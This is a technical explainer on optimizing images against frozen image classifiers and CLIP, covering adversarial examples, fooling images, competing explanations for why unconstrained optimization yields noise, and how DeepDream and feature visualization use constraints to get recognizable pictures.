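# What happens when images are optimized against frozen classifiers and CLIP

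## What does it mean to optimize an image against a frozen scorer?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a number for each category in a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "bell pepper". Engineers build classifiers to label photographs, but anyone with a copy of one can also use it to make a picture. They choose a category, start from some image, and have a program adjust the pixels a little at a time to raise that category's number as high as it will go. The classifier is then a frozen scorer, which is a trained network whose weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed and whose output the program tries to maximize.

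*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the method to 2009 work by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others, who called it activation maximization. Researchers first used it to study what networks respond to, and later to attack them. From 2021, people also used it to make pictures from written descriptions. Without limits on the image, the result is often odd. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture that CaffeNet, a standard classifier, labels "bell pepper", but a person can see only fine-grained noise in it.

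### Changing the image instead of the weights

Ordinary training changes a network's weights while keeping the images fixed. The program gives the network a labelled photograph, measures how wrong the output is, and uses an algorithm called back-propagation to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller. Back-propagation works backwards through the network's layers from the output. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with other photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) trained a classifier this way on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

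They then used the same algorithm with the roles exchanged. The weights stayed fixed, and back-propagation went one stage further, down to the pixels. This is input optimization, and its basic step is

x ← x + η∇s(x)

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 values, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. The score s(x) is the number the frozen scorer returns for the image. The gradient ∇s(x) is a list of the same length as x, and each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel value increases. The step size η is a small positive number that the experimenter chooses by trial. The arrow means "replace". The program adds η times the gradient to the image, scores the new image, computes a new gradient there, and repeats until it has taken a set number of steps or the score has passed some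 threshold.

The starting image can be random noise, a flat grey field or a real photograph, and the choice affects the result a good deal. Gradients are convenient but not essential, because a program can also try many variants of an image and keep the ones that score higher. This works even for someone who can query the scorer but has no access to its weights.

The rule has no term for how the image looks to a person. The gradient describes how this network's output changes near this image, and every change that raises the output counts equally, whether it draws a feather or adds a speckle. Any preference for images that look like ordinary pictures has to come from outside the rule.

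### Which number to maximize

The score can be the network's final output or any intermediate number it computes. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the usual choices. One is a single neuron, meaning one unit's activation at one position in the image. Another is a channel, which is the same unit's activation across all positions. A third is a whole layer, which is what DeepDream targets.

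At the output end there are two options that sound alike. A logit is the classifier's raw score for a class. The class probability comes from the logits through a function named softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where z_c is the logit for the wanted class c and the sum runs over all classes k. Because of the sum, the probability of "ostrich" can go up without the image becoming any more ostrich-like, so long as the logits of the other classes go down. With only two classes, raising the ostrich logit by 2 and lowering its rival by 2 have exactly the same effect on the probability.

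Simonyan and colleagues maximized logits for this reason, and found that maximizing probabilities gave less striking images. Olah and colleagues had the same experience but were less sure of the cause, and suggested that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through. Nguyen and colleagues give an argument for probabilities. An image with a very high logit for "hartebeest" is likely to have a high logit for "impala" as well, sometimes a higher one, because the two antelopes look similar. Maximizing a logit favours any evidence of the class, whereas maximizing the probability, or its logarithm, favours evidence that distinguishes the class from others, so neither is the right target for every purpose.

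A classifier can score only the categories on its list. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, removed that limit. One of its two networks turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pulled the vectors of matching images and texts closer in direction and pushed those of mismatched ones apart.

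The CLIP score of an image for a text is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector v and the text's vector c:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction matters. The value can run from −1 to 1, but in practice the range is much narrower. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative value and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4. Their metric, also called CLIPScore, is the cosine multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero, so published figures are easy to confuse with the cosine itself. The rescaling makes little difference for input optimization. The text and its vector stay fixed, and the optimizer changes the image until its vector points the same way as the text's.

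### Adversarial examples and norm bounds

Input optimization that starts from a real photograph and makes only very small changes produces what Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named an adversarial example in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign label l to x + r, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. In one set of pictures, the wrong label was "ostrich" for every image, and the altered images looked the same as the originals to a person. The average distortion over 64 of them was about 0.0065.

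The smallest change is usually defined using a norm, which assigns a single size to a whole list of changes. Szegedy and colleagues minimized the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Later work more often fixes a limit in advance and measures how much damage a change within that limit can do. The limit is called a norm bound and written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image and ε is the maximum size allowed. Under the max norm (or L∞ norm), no pixel value may change by more than ε. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, with ε = 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

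If a step takes the image beyond the permitted distance from the original, the program moves it back to the nearest point within that distance. Gradient descent with this correction is called projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses it as the standard attack.

The bound also helps show when the scorer is wrong. If nobody can tell the altered photograph from the original, the correct label has not changed and the scorer has made an error. Without a bound, the image can change without limit, and a high score might belong to a good picture of an ostrich or to static, so a person has to look at the image to find out. In the wider sense, an adversarial pattern is any image content that raises a scorer's output without showing a person what the score is supposed to measure. The invisible change to a photograph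 and the noisy "bell pepper" are both examples.

### Two kinds of generator

Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, so one way to keep a search among picture-like images is to have a second network, called a generator, produce them from random numbers. Two generator designs recur in this literature.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and updating the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real.

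A GAN's generator also follows the gradient of a learned scorer, the discriminator, but unlike a frozen scorer, the discriminator keeps learning. If the generator finds a trick that earns a high score, the next round of training teaches the discriminator to recognize it. *Generative Adversarial Nets* warns against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then collapse many different input codes into the same image.

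Once a GAN is trained, we can discard the discriminator and use the generator G to produce images. The optimizer then updates the generator's input code z instead of the pixels, using z ← z + η∇_z s(G(z)). The gradient is computed by backpropagating through the scorer and then through the generator.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) add random noise to a training image in 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the image remains. They train a network to estimate the added noise from the noisy image and the step number. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and goes through the steps in reverse, each time subtracting part of the estimated noise and adding back a little fresh noise. An outside scorer can influence the image at each of the 1,000 steps, as classifier guidance does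 by adding a classifier's gradient.

### How researchers grade generated images

Papers on image generators report statistics over thousands of pictures and rarely report what people think of each one. Four of these statistics are very common.

- The Inception Score is high if a classifier assigns each generated image confidently to a few categories while the whole set covers many categories.
- The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, measures how far apart generated and real images lie in a classifier's feature space (the space of its internal activations), by comparing the means and spreads of the two sets; lower is better.
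- Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of a feature space that real images occupy, and so it stands for realism.
- Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy, and so it stands for variety.

Ho and colleagues reported an Inception Score of 9.46 and an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They computed that FID against the training images. The same model's FID against the test images was 5.24, so FID values from different papers are only comparable if the reference set is the same.

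Both the Inception Score and FID depend on the Inception network, a classifier that learned its features from labelled photographs. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID partly because the Inception Score doesn't compare generated images with real ones. The paper tested FID on images damaged with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily as the damage increased. This is decent evidence that FID works for ordinary kinds of damage, but weaker evidence that it works for images optimized against a classifier, because FID itself relies on a closely related network. A safer check is a held-out judge, a person or model that rates the result and was not the target of the optimization. People are more convincing judges than models, because two networks with similar training may make the same mistakes.

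### Where a search can be constrained

There are four places to intervene if the bare update rule gives noise.

The most direct way to influence the result is to change how the image is represented. Instead of raw pixels, the optimizer can adjust, for example, the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, so that a step of a given size produces more broad structure and less speckle. The objective can also include a penalty for unnatural images. Simonyan and colleagues maximized s(x) − λ‖x‖², where λ sets how strongly extreme pixel values are penalized, and others penalize differences between neighbouring pixels.

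Augmentations are random changes made to the image just before scoring. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it slightly at every step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect after these changes, but a drawing of a dog is still recognizable.

A generator restricts the search to images it can produce. This restriction can be strong, and it makes it harder to tell what the scorer contributed. If the result looks like a bell pepper, the resemblance may come from what the generator learned about peppers, not from what the scorer learned.

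The remaining place to intervene is the scorer's own training, the only option that changes the scorer rather than the search. Adversarial training, for example, trains the classifier on altered images to keep small changes from affecting its output.

Practical systems combine these. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP as the frozen scorer and optimizes the latent code of VQGAN, a GAN-type generator. At each of 400 steps, the program generates the image, takes many random crops, flips, distorts and recolours them, adds noise, and averages the CLIP loss over all the copies. The team also added a penalty on large values in the code because the generator and the augmentations together still left patches of unwanted texture.

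These scorers do well on ordinary images, but that doesn't tell us when a higher score means a better picture during optimization. Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with expert ratings of how well captions described photographs, and found a rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement in ordering). The best earlier metric in their comparison reached 0.50, and it needed captions written by people to compare against. But nobody had altered those photographs to raise their scores. An optimizer tries images that no photographer would take and keeps whichever score highest, for whatever reason.

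## What comes out when nothing constrains the image, and why?

Usually the search ends at a picture that the scorer rates very highly but a person can't recognize. The earliest experiment was an exception. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues looked for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit of a trained network. They started with random pixels, followed the gradient, and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples. Nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern for a given unit, and even the patterns for units three layers deep looked interpretable.

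Their networks were small and trained without labels, some on handwritten digits 28 pixels wide and others on patches of natural photographs 12 pixels wide. One of the two designs was a denoising autoencoder, which learns to repair corrupted images. Any of these differences from later classifiers could explain the clean results. But the experiment does show that gradient ascent on a frozen network doesn't always produce noise.

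The "ostrich" photographs of Szegedy and colleagues showed that invisible changes could make a classifier produce any label. Their tests on handwritten digits showed that this depends little on the size of the change. Optimized changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassify every training digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger, caused no errors in the same network. The optimizer had found rare directions in which the network's output changes very fast.

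### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) optimized images without starting from a photograph. They had hoped to get recognizable pictures. Instead they got what they called fooling images, which a person can't recognize but a classifier labels with near certainty.

Most of their searches used evolution instead of gradients, so they needed only the classifier's output probabilities. For each class, the program keeps the image that has scored highest so far. It picks one of these images at random, changes it randomly, and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image scores higher than the stored image for any class, it replaces that image.

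The team tried two ways of representing an image. In the direct one, every pixel value mutates independently, starting from random noise. In the other, a small evolving function called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to give symmetry and repetition. CPPNs can produce images that both people and classifiers recognize. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognizable pictures with them by picking the ones they liked, and an ImageNet classifier often labelled those pictures sensibly.

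The two target networks were LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, and a copy of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier whose top prediction was wrong 42.6% of the time. Confidence here means the softmax probability of the wanted class.

| Search | Target | Confidence reached |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved pixels | Digits | Median 99.99% by 200 generations |
| Evolved CPPNs | Digits | Median 99.99% by 200 generations |
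| Evolved pixels | ImageNet | Median 21.59% after 20,000 generations; at least 99% for 45 of 1,000 classes |
| Evolved CPPNs | ImageNet | Median 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
| Gradient ascent on pixels | ImageNet | 99.99%, the level at which the program stopped |

The median confidence of 88% is about what the classifier gives natural photographs. The evolved pixel images look like television static, the evolved CPPN images look like wallpaper, and the images from gradient ascent look different from both. Since evolution produced fooling images without using gradients, they are not a by-product of following gradients. Blind search has limits, though, because randomly mutating nearly 200,000 separate pixel values failed for most ImageNet classes.

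Classifiers of small images can be fooled without an evolutionary search. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit classifier, and it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them. Its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. To get a particular class on CIFAR-10, they took a single gradient step from random noise, which worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the elaborate structure in the evolved images came from the search method and isn't needed to fool a classifier. This seems right for digits and CIFAR-10, but they left open whether ImageNet is different.

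### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious response is to train on the images that fooled the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, filled it with CPPN images that had fooled the first network, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and ran evolution again.

Retraining on fooling images didn't help on digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that scored 99.99% confidence. Retraining looks successful on ImageNet, where training with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%.

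A further test makes that result less impressive. The team gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had therefore learned, at least partly, to detect the style of CPPN images, including recognizable ones. The team suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits, which would explain why the two datasets gave opposite results. The 11.7% figure is evidence of resistance to one kind of search, and the paper reports no test of the retrained network against gradient ascent.

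Gradient ascent remained the usual method for feature visualization, and it still produced noisy images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that noise and meaningless fine patterns dominate the image even with a carefully tuned learning rate (the step size η). A long enough run usually brings out some of what the neuron detects, but it is buried in the noise. They don't fully understand why these patterns form. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and different experiments provide evidence about each.

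### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the simplest possible scorer. A linear scorer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so s(x) = w · x, and a change δ to the image changes the score by w · δ. If no input may change by more than ε, the best choice is to move each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

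where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any single pixel stays at ε however big the image is, while the gain grows with n.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If all the weights have the same size and the weight vector has norm 1, each weight has size 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, and the sizes add up to √150,528, or about 388. Moving every input by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit file, then raises the score by 388/255, or about 1.52.

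A change of 1.52 is large compared with how much the score varies between ordinary images. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score also has a standard deviation of 0.25, because the weights have norm 1, so the invisible change moved the score by about six standard deviations. If the program had picked the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions would have canceled, and the typical effect would have been only about 0.004. Szegedy and colleagues saw this gap between optimized changes and random noise.

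The figure of six standard deviations holds only for independent pixels, and neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be bright or dark together. Suppose the inputs come in neighbouring pairs with a correlation of 0.95 and no other dependence. If the two weights in each pair have opposite signs, the shared variation cancels, the score's standard deviation drops to about 0.056, and the same gain of 1.52 is worth 27 standard deviations. If they have the same sign, the standard deviation rises to 0.35 and the gain is worth 4.4. In the extreme case where all inputs rise and fall together and all weights have the same sign, the gain is less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation. A scorer with fine-grained weights is therefore far more vulnerable than one with smooth weights, and the change that exploits fine-grained weights looks like speckle.

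A neural network isn't linear, but near any given image its gradient plays the part of w. This gave Goodfellow and colleagues a very cheap attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the training loss for the correct label y, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The attack takes one backward pass. To raise a score s, one can use its gradient in place of the loss gradient. With ε = 0.25 on digits, the method made a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Training the network on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, and the error rate was still at least 86.2%.

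The best evidence for the linear explanation comes from a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which is one weighted sum followed by a squashing function, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after the sign attack, and the pattern the attack added didn't look related to 3s or 7s. The model has no hidden layers or convolutions, so neither is necessary for the attack to work.

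Evidence from deep networks contradicts the literal version of the theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along straight lines through the input space. It found that an image and its attacked version lay in different linear regions of the network, whereas the theory, taken literally, puts them in the same one. The network was also less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. These results disprove the assumption that the network is linear around the image. They are weaker evidence against the idea that small gains add up, because the attack needs only slopes that stay mostly favourable along the way.

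The linear account explains why a small change can move the score so far, but it doesn't explain why the most effective change means nothing to a person, because the sum is the same whether the weights trace the outline of an ostrich or look like static.

### Strided convolutions and pooling

One candidate is the way image networks process pixels. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, and in a strided convolution the filter moves more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the rest fall under only one. Back-propagation sums the contributions from every position that covers a pixel, so the gradient tends to be larger at every second pixel. In two dimensions, this produces a checkerboard. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block,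 also makes the gradient uneven because it sends the block's whole gradient to a single position.

*Feature Visualization* shows these checkerboards in the gradients of a real network, and Olah and colleagues think they are an important part of the explanation. The checkerboards probably account for much of the regular texture in images made by gradient ascent. The gradient is correct in these cases, because the score does depend more on some pixels than on their neighbours. A search without gradients could exploit the same unevenness.

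But the effect can't be the root cause. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for fully connected digit networks, which have no sliding filters, strides or pooling. Logistic regression has none of these either.

### Predictive features that people don't see

The noise may be meaningful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain real statistical clues to the label that people don't notice, and that classifiers learn these clues because training optimizes only for accuracy.

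They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E means the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust. It helps the classifier on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image.

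Their central experiment tests whether adversarial changes carry such features. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a new target class, then made a small adversarial change so that a standard classifier assigned the image to that class. They labelled the changed image with the target class. The new training set looks wrong to a person, because a picture of a dog may be labelled "frog". They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

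With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9% right. Gabriel Goh found that slight traces of the visible features can leak into the random labels and explain a small part of this accuracy. The other version avoids this problem by assigning target classes by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "frog". A network that learned the visible features would then be wrong on nearly every test photograph. The network trained this way still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so the tiny changes must have contained information about the real classes.

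The theory also explains why the best classifier might depend on such features even with unlimited data. In a simple model from Ilyas and colleagues, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. If the features vary independently, the most accurate linear rule weights each one by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose one feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, but the rule gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 10. Shifting the second feature by just over 0.2 toward the other class then makes the rule misclassify a typical member of either class. Natural images vary little in their fine detail, so any clue to the class in that detail gets a large weight. This could be why the static looks the way it does, and it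 fills a gap in the linear account.

The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether this extends from small changes to images made from nothing. When they evolved images on one ImageNet network and showed them to a second with the same design but different random starting weights, the second gave the same label to 64.4% of them, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 classes. Between two different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the agreement was 17% to 21%. But the same-design networks were both at least 99% confident on only 6.1% of the images, and when they agreed on a label, the original network was nearly always more confident. So the search finds some patterns common to networks trained on the same data, along with others specific to the target network.

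A person can recognize some of the common part after being told the label. The "starfish" image contains the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. The phrase "features people don't see" is therefore a little too strong, at least for images of this kind.

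Such features don't explain every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network can't learn anything useful. A newer paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The relabelling result still shows that at least some adversarial patterns carry real information about the class.

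### Input gradients that training leaves loose

Training checks a classifier's outputs, and it never directly checks how those outputs change when the pixels change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this into a short proof. Take a classifier with logits z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on, and add the same function g(x) to every one of them. The gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x), and g can be anything, so the logit gradients can point anywhere. The class probabilities don't change at all:

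log p̃_c = (z_c + g) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ + g)
= (z_c + g) − (g + log Σₖ exp(zₖ))
= log p_c

The accuracy and the training loss therefore stay the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who makes pictures by maximizing a class logit, because two classifiers that give the same predictions for every image can lead the search to very different pictures.

The same equation limits the argument. Since g cancels out of log p_c, it also cancels out of the gradient of log p_c, which is what classifier guidance uses. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, nevertheless cite the result as a reason to distrust guidance from ordinary classifiers. Their appendix repeats the proof and extends it to classifiers that work on noisy images. But adding g changes only the gradients of the network's raw outputs, before softmax normalizes them.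 The guidance gradient stays the same on both clean and noisy images. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves noted that the gradients of the loss, which is −log p_c for the correct class, don't change.

A separate argument from Srinivas and Fleuret does apply to log-probabilities. They add a small, high-frequency ripple, a·sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most a, but changes its slope by up to a × m for each input, so a ripple of height 0.001 with m = 10,000 can change the slope by 10.

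In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) prove that a classifier's error can shrink to zero while its log-probability gradients stay wrong. They measure the error by the KL divergence, a distance between the predicted class probabilities and the true ones, which cross-entropy training tries to reduce. In a simulation with 50 inputs, they multiplied the true probability by a ripple and made the ripple progressively faster and shallower. The divergence fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With a slightly taller ripple, the divergence still fell, from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

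They also prove that if the classifier is about as smooth as the true probabilities, a small divergence does guarantee accurate gradients. They caution that typical deep networks may not meet all of their conditions. So the theory shows that good predictions alone don't guarantee accurate gradients, but it doesn't show that trained classifiers contain such ripples.

Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments come closer to an answer, though only for logits. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, then made images by gradient ascent on the logits and had an independently trained classifier try to name the class. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 78.0%, and the classifier named the class correctly for 59.5% of its images. They trained another network with a penalty designed to make its logit gradients a worse match for the real distribution of images. Its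 accuracy was only slightly lower, at 74.9%, but the classifier's success rate fell to 16.4%. A penalty on large gradients instead raised the success rate to 80.1%, with an accuracy of 76.6%.

Networks of similar accuracy can therefore give images of very different quality, as the theory suggests. But none of the images looked realistic, and their quality was scored by another classifier, which may respond to the same invisible features as the network under test. Loose constraints on gradients also can't explain why images that fool one network fool others. If training left gradients entirely free, nothing would make independently trained networks agree on the label of an image that looks like wallpaper.

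### Many images, one output

A classifier reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000, so huge numbers of images must share each output. If the classifier were linear, an image could change in at least 149,528 independent directions without changing any of the 1,000 outputs. The same count holds for tiny changes to the input of a smooth network. Reaching a given output vector therefore fixes less than 1% of the image's degrees of freedom. With a linear classifier, gradient steps never move the image in directions that don't affect the outputs, so any noise the starting image has in those directions remains.

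Nguyen and colleagues favoured a related explanation for their fooling images. A classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes, and the region it assigns to "lion" may be far larger than the part that contains lions. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it is far from any real photograph. They suggested that a model of how likely each image is to occur might resist fooling, since it could discount improbable images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one digit classifier that models its inputs, and the sign attack with ε = 0.25 still gave a 97.5% error rate. That test covered only one type of model and used altered digits instead of images made from scratch, but it shows that modelling the inputs isn't enough by itself to prevent fooling.

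Ilyas and colleagues showed that two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same internal representation in a classifier. They took two unrelated photographs and changed the first by gradient descent until its representation, the list of activations just before the network's output, nearly matched the second's. With a standard network, the changed photograph still looked more like the original than like the second photograph.

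The same experiment with an adversarially trained network, which had learned from attacked images, produced images that kept the content of the second photograph. That network also compresses its input into a much shorter list of numbers, so compression makes illegible solutions possible but doesn't by itself determine whether the search ends at one. That depends on which properties of the image the representation records. Ordinary training lets it record any property that predicts the label, including some that the optimizer can alter with only a tiny change to each pixel.

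## How do DeepDream and feature visualization get recognizable pictures?

Both methods use the gradients of ordinary classifiers and get recognizable pictures by limiting the search. In *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise a classifier's score for "banana". Following the gradient alone didn't work very well. The pictures became recognizable once the researchers also required the image to share some statistics with natural images, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels. A network trained only to tell categories apart therefore contains a fair amount of the information needed to draw them.

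### DeepDream step by step

The same post introduced the technique that became DeepDream. Here nobody chooses a category. The user supplies a photograph and picks one of the network's layers, and the program strengthens whatever that layer already responds to. Google released the code two weeks later with a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), as a notebook titled *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. With its default settings, the notebook runs GoogLeNet and does the following:

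1. Shrink the photograph by a factor of 1.4 three times, which gives four sizes, called octaves. A photograph 1,024 pixels wide also gets versions about 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide. Start with the smallest.
2. Shift the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction. Pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other.
3. Run the network up to the chosen layer and compute the gradient of half the sum of the layer's squared activations.
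4. Divide the gradient by its average absolute value, multiply it by 1.5, and add it to the image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and this step changes them by 1.5 on average.
5. Undo the shift and clip any values outside the valid range. Do steps 2 to 5 ten times.
6. Subtract the shrunken photograph to isolate the detail that the program has added. Enlarge this detail, add it to the photograph at the next size, and go back to step 2.

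The squares in step 3 create a feedback loop. If the layer's activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, then

∇ ½Σᵢ aᵢ² = Σᵢ aᵢ∇aᵢ

A unit with an activation of 10 gets ten times the weight of a unit with an activation of 1, so the program mostly strengthens the responses that are already strong. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the bird-related units are slightly active, and the first step makes the cloud a little more bird-like. Those units then respond more strongly, so they get more weight in the next step. After enough steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky.

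The animals come from the training data. Mordvintsev and colleagues note that their network was trained mostly on images of animals, and a network trained on photographs of places produced buildings and landscapes. The additions also depend on the starting photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. Optimizing for early layers adds strokes and simple ornaments, while optimizing for later ones adds whole objects. The notebook can also repeatedly zoom in on the result by 5% and feed it back in. After some rounds the original photograph no longer matters, and even random noise works as a starting image.

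The random shift counteracts the checkerboards that strided layers leave in the gradient. A checkerboard keeps its position in the network's input, so after each shift it falls on different pixels of the picture, and over several steps much of it averages out. Using different sizes helps because a layer responds to patterns of a roughly fixed size in pixels. A pattern 100 pixels wide covers more than a quarter of the width of the smallest version but only a tenth of the full-size one. TensorFlow's Korean tutorial *딥드림 (DeepDream)* lists three problems with using a single size: the image is noisy, its resolution is low, and the patterns are all equally coarse.

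The notebook presents these as tricks that its makers found useful, and it doesn't measure what each contributes. The small number of optimization steps probably also helps. Forty steps of average size 1.5 can change the pixels by at most about 60 levels out of 255 on average, so much of the photograph survives. Google's *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023, but Keras' *Deep Dream* example implements the method in current software, with three image sizes, 20 steps at each, and a weighted sum over four layers.

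### Dumbbells with arms

When Mordvintsev and colleagues made pictures for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

Unlike the noise, the arm is a real regularity in the training photographs, so a limit that favours natural images will keep it and may even strengthen it. Correcting this error probably requires different photographs. People can easily spot the error, which is one reason researchers wanted readable pictures.

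### From no constraint to real photographs

*Feature Visualization* orders methods by how much they constrain the image. At one end, an unconstrained search finds adversarial patterns. At the other, instead of generating images, the researcher looks through a dataset for photographs that strongly activate the unit. The methods in between are penalties on fine detail, random transformations, and learned models of what images look like.

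With weak constraints, most of the picture's content is there because it raised the score, but it may have little to do with how the network behaves on photographs. Strong constraints make the picture look real, but it can then include things that only accompany what raised the score. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

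### Penalties on fine detail

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ ( |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}| )

The optimizer then maximizes s(x) − λ·TV(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Consider a grey image 224 pixels wide and high, with values from 0 to 1. A checkerboard whose neighbouring pixels differ by only 0.02 is hard to see, but the image has 99,904 pairs of neighbours, so the total variation is about 1,998. A single black-to-white edge from top to bottom adds only 224. The penalty therefore suppresses faint speckle effectively. But fur, feathers and leaf veins also consist of many small differences, which it penalizes at the same rate as noise. It penalizes edges too, so a high λ removes them along with the speckle.

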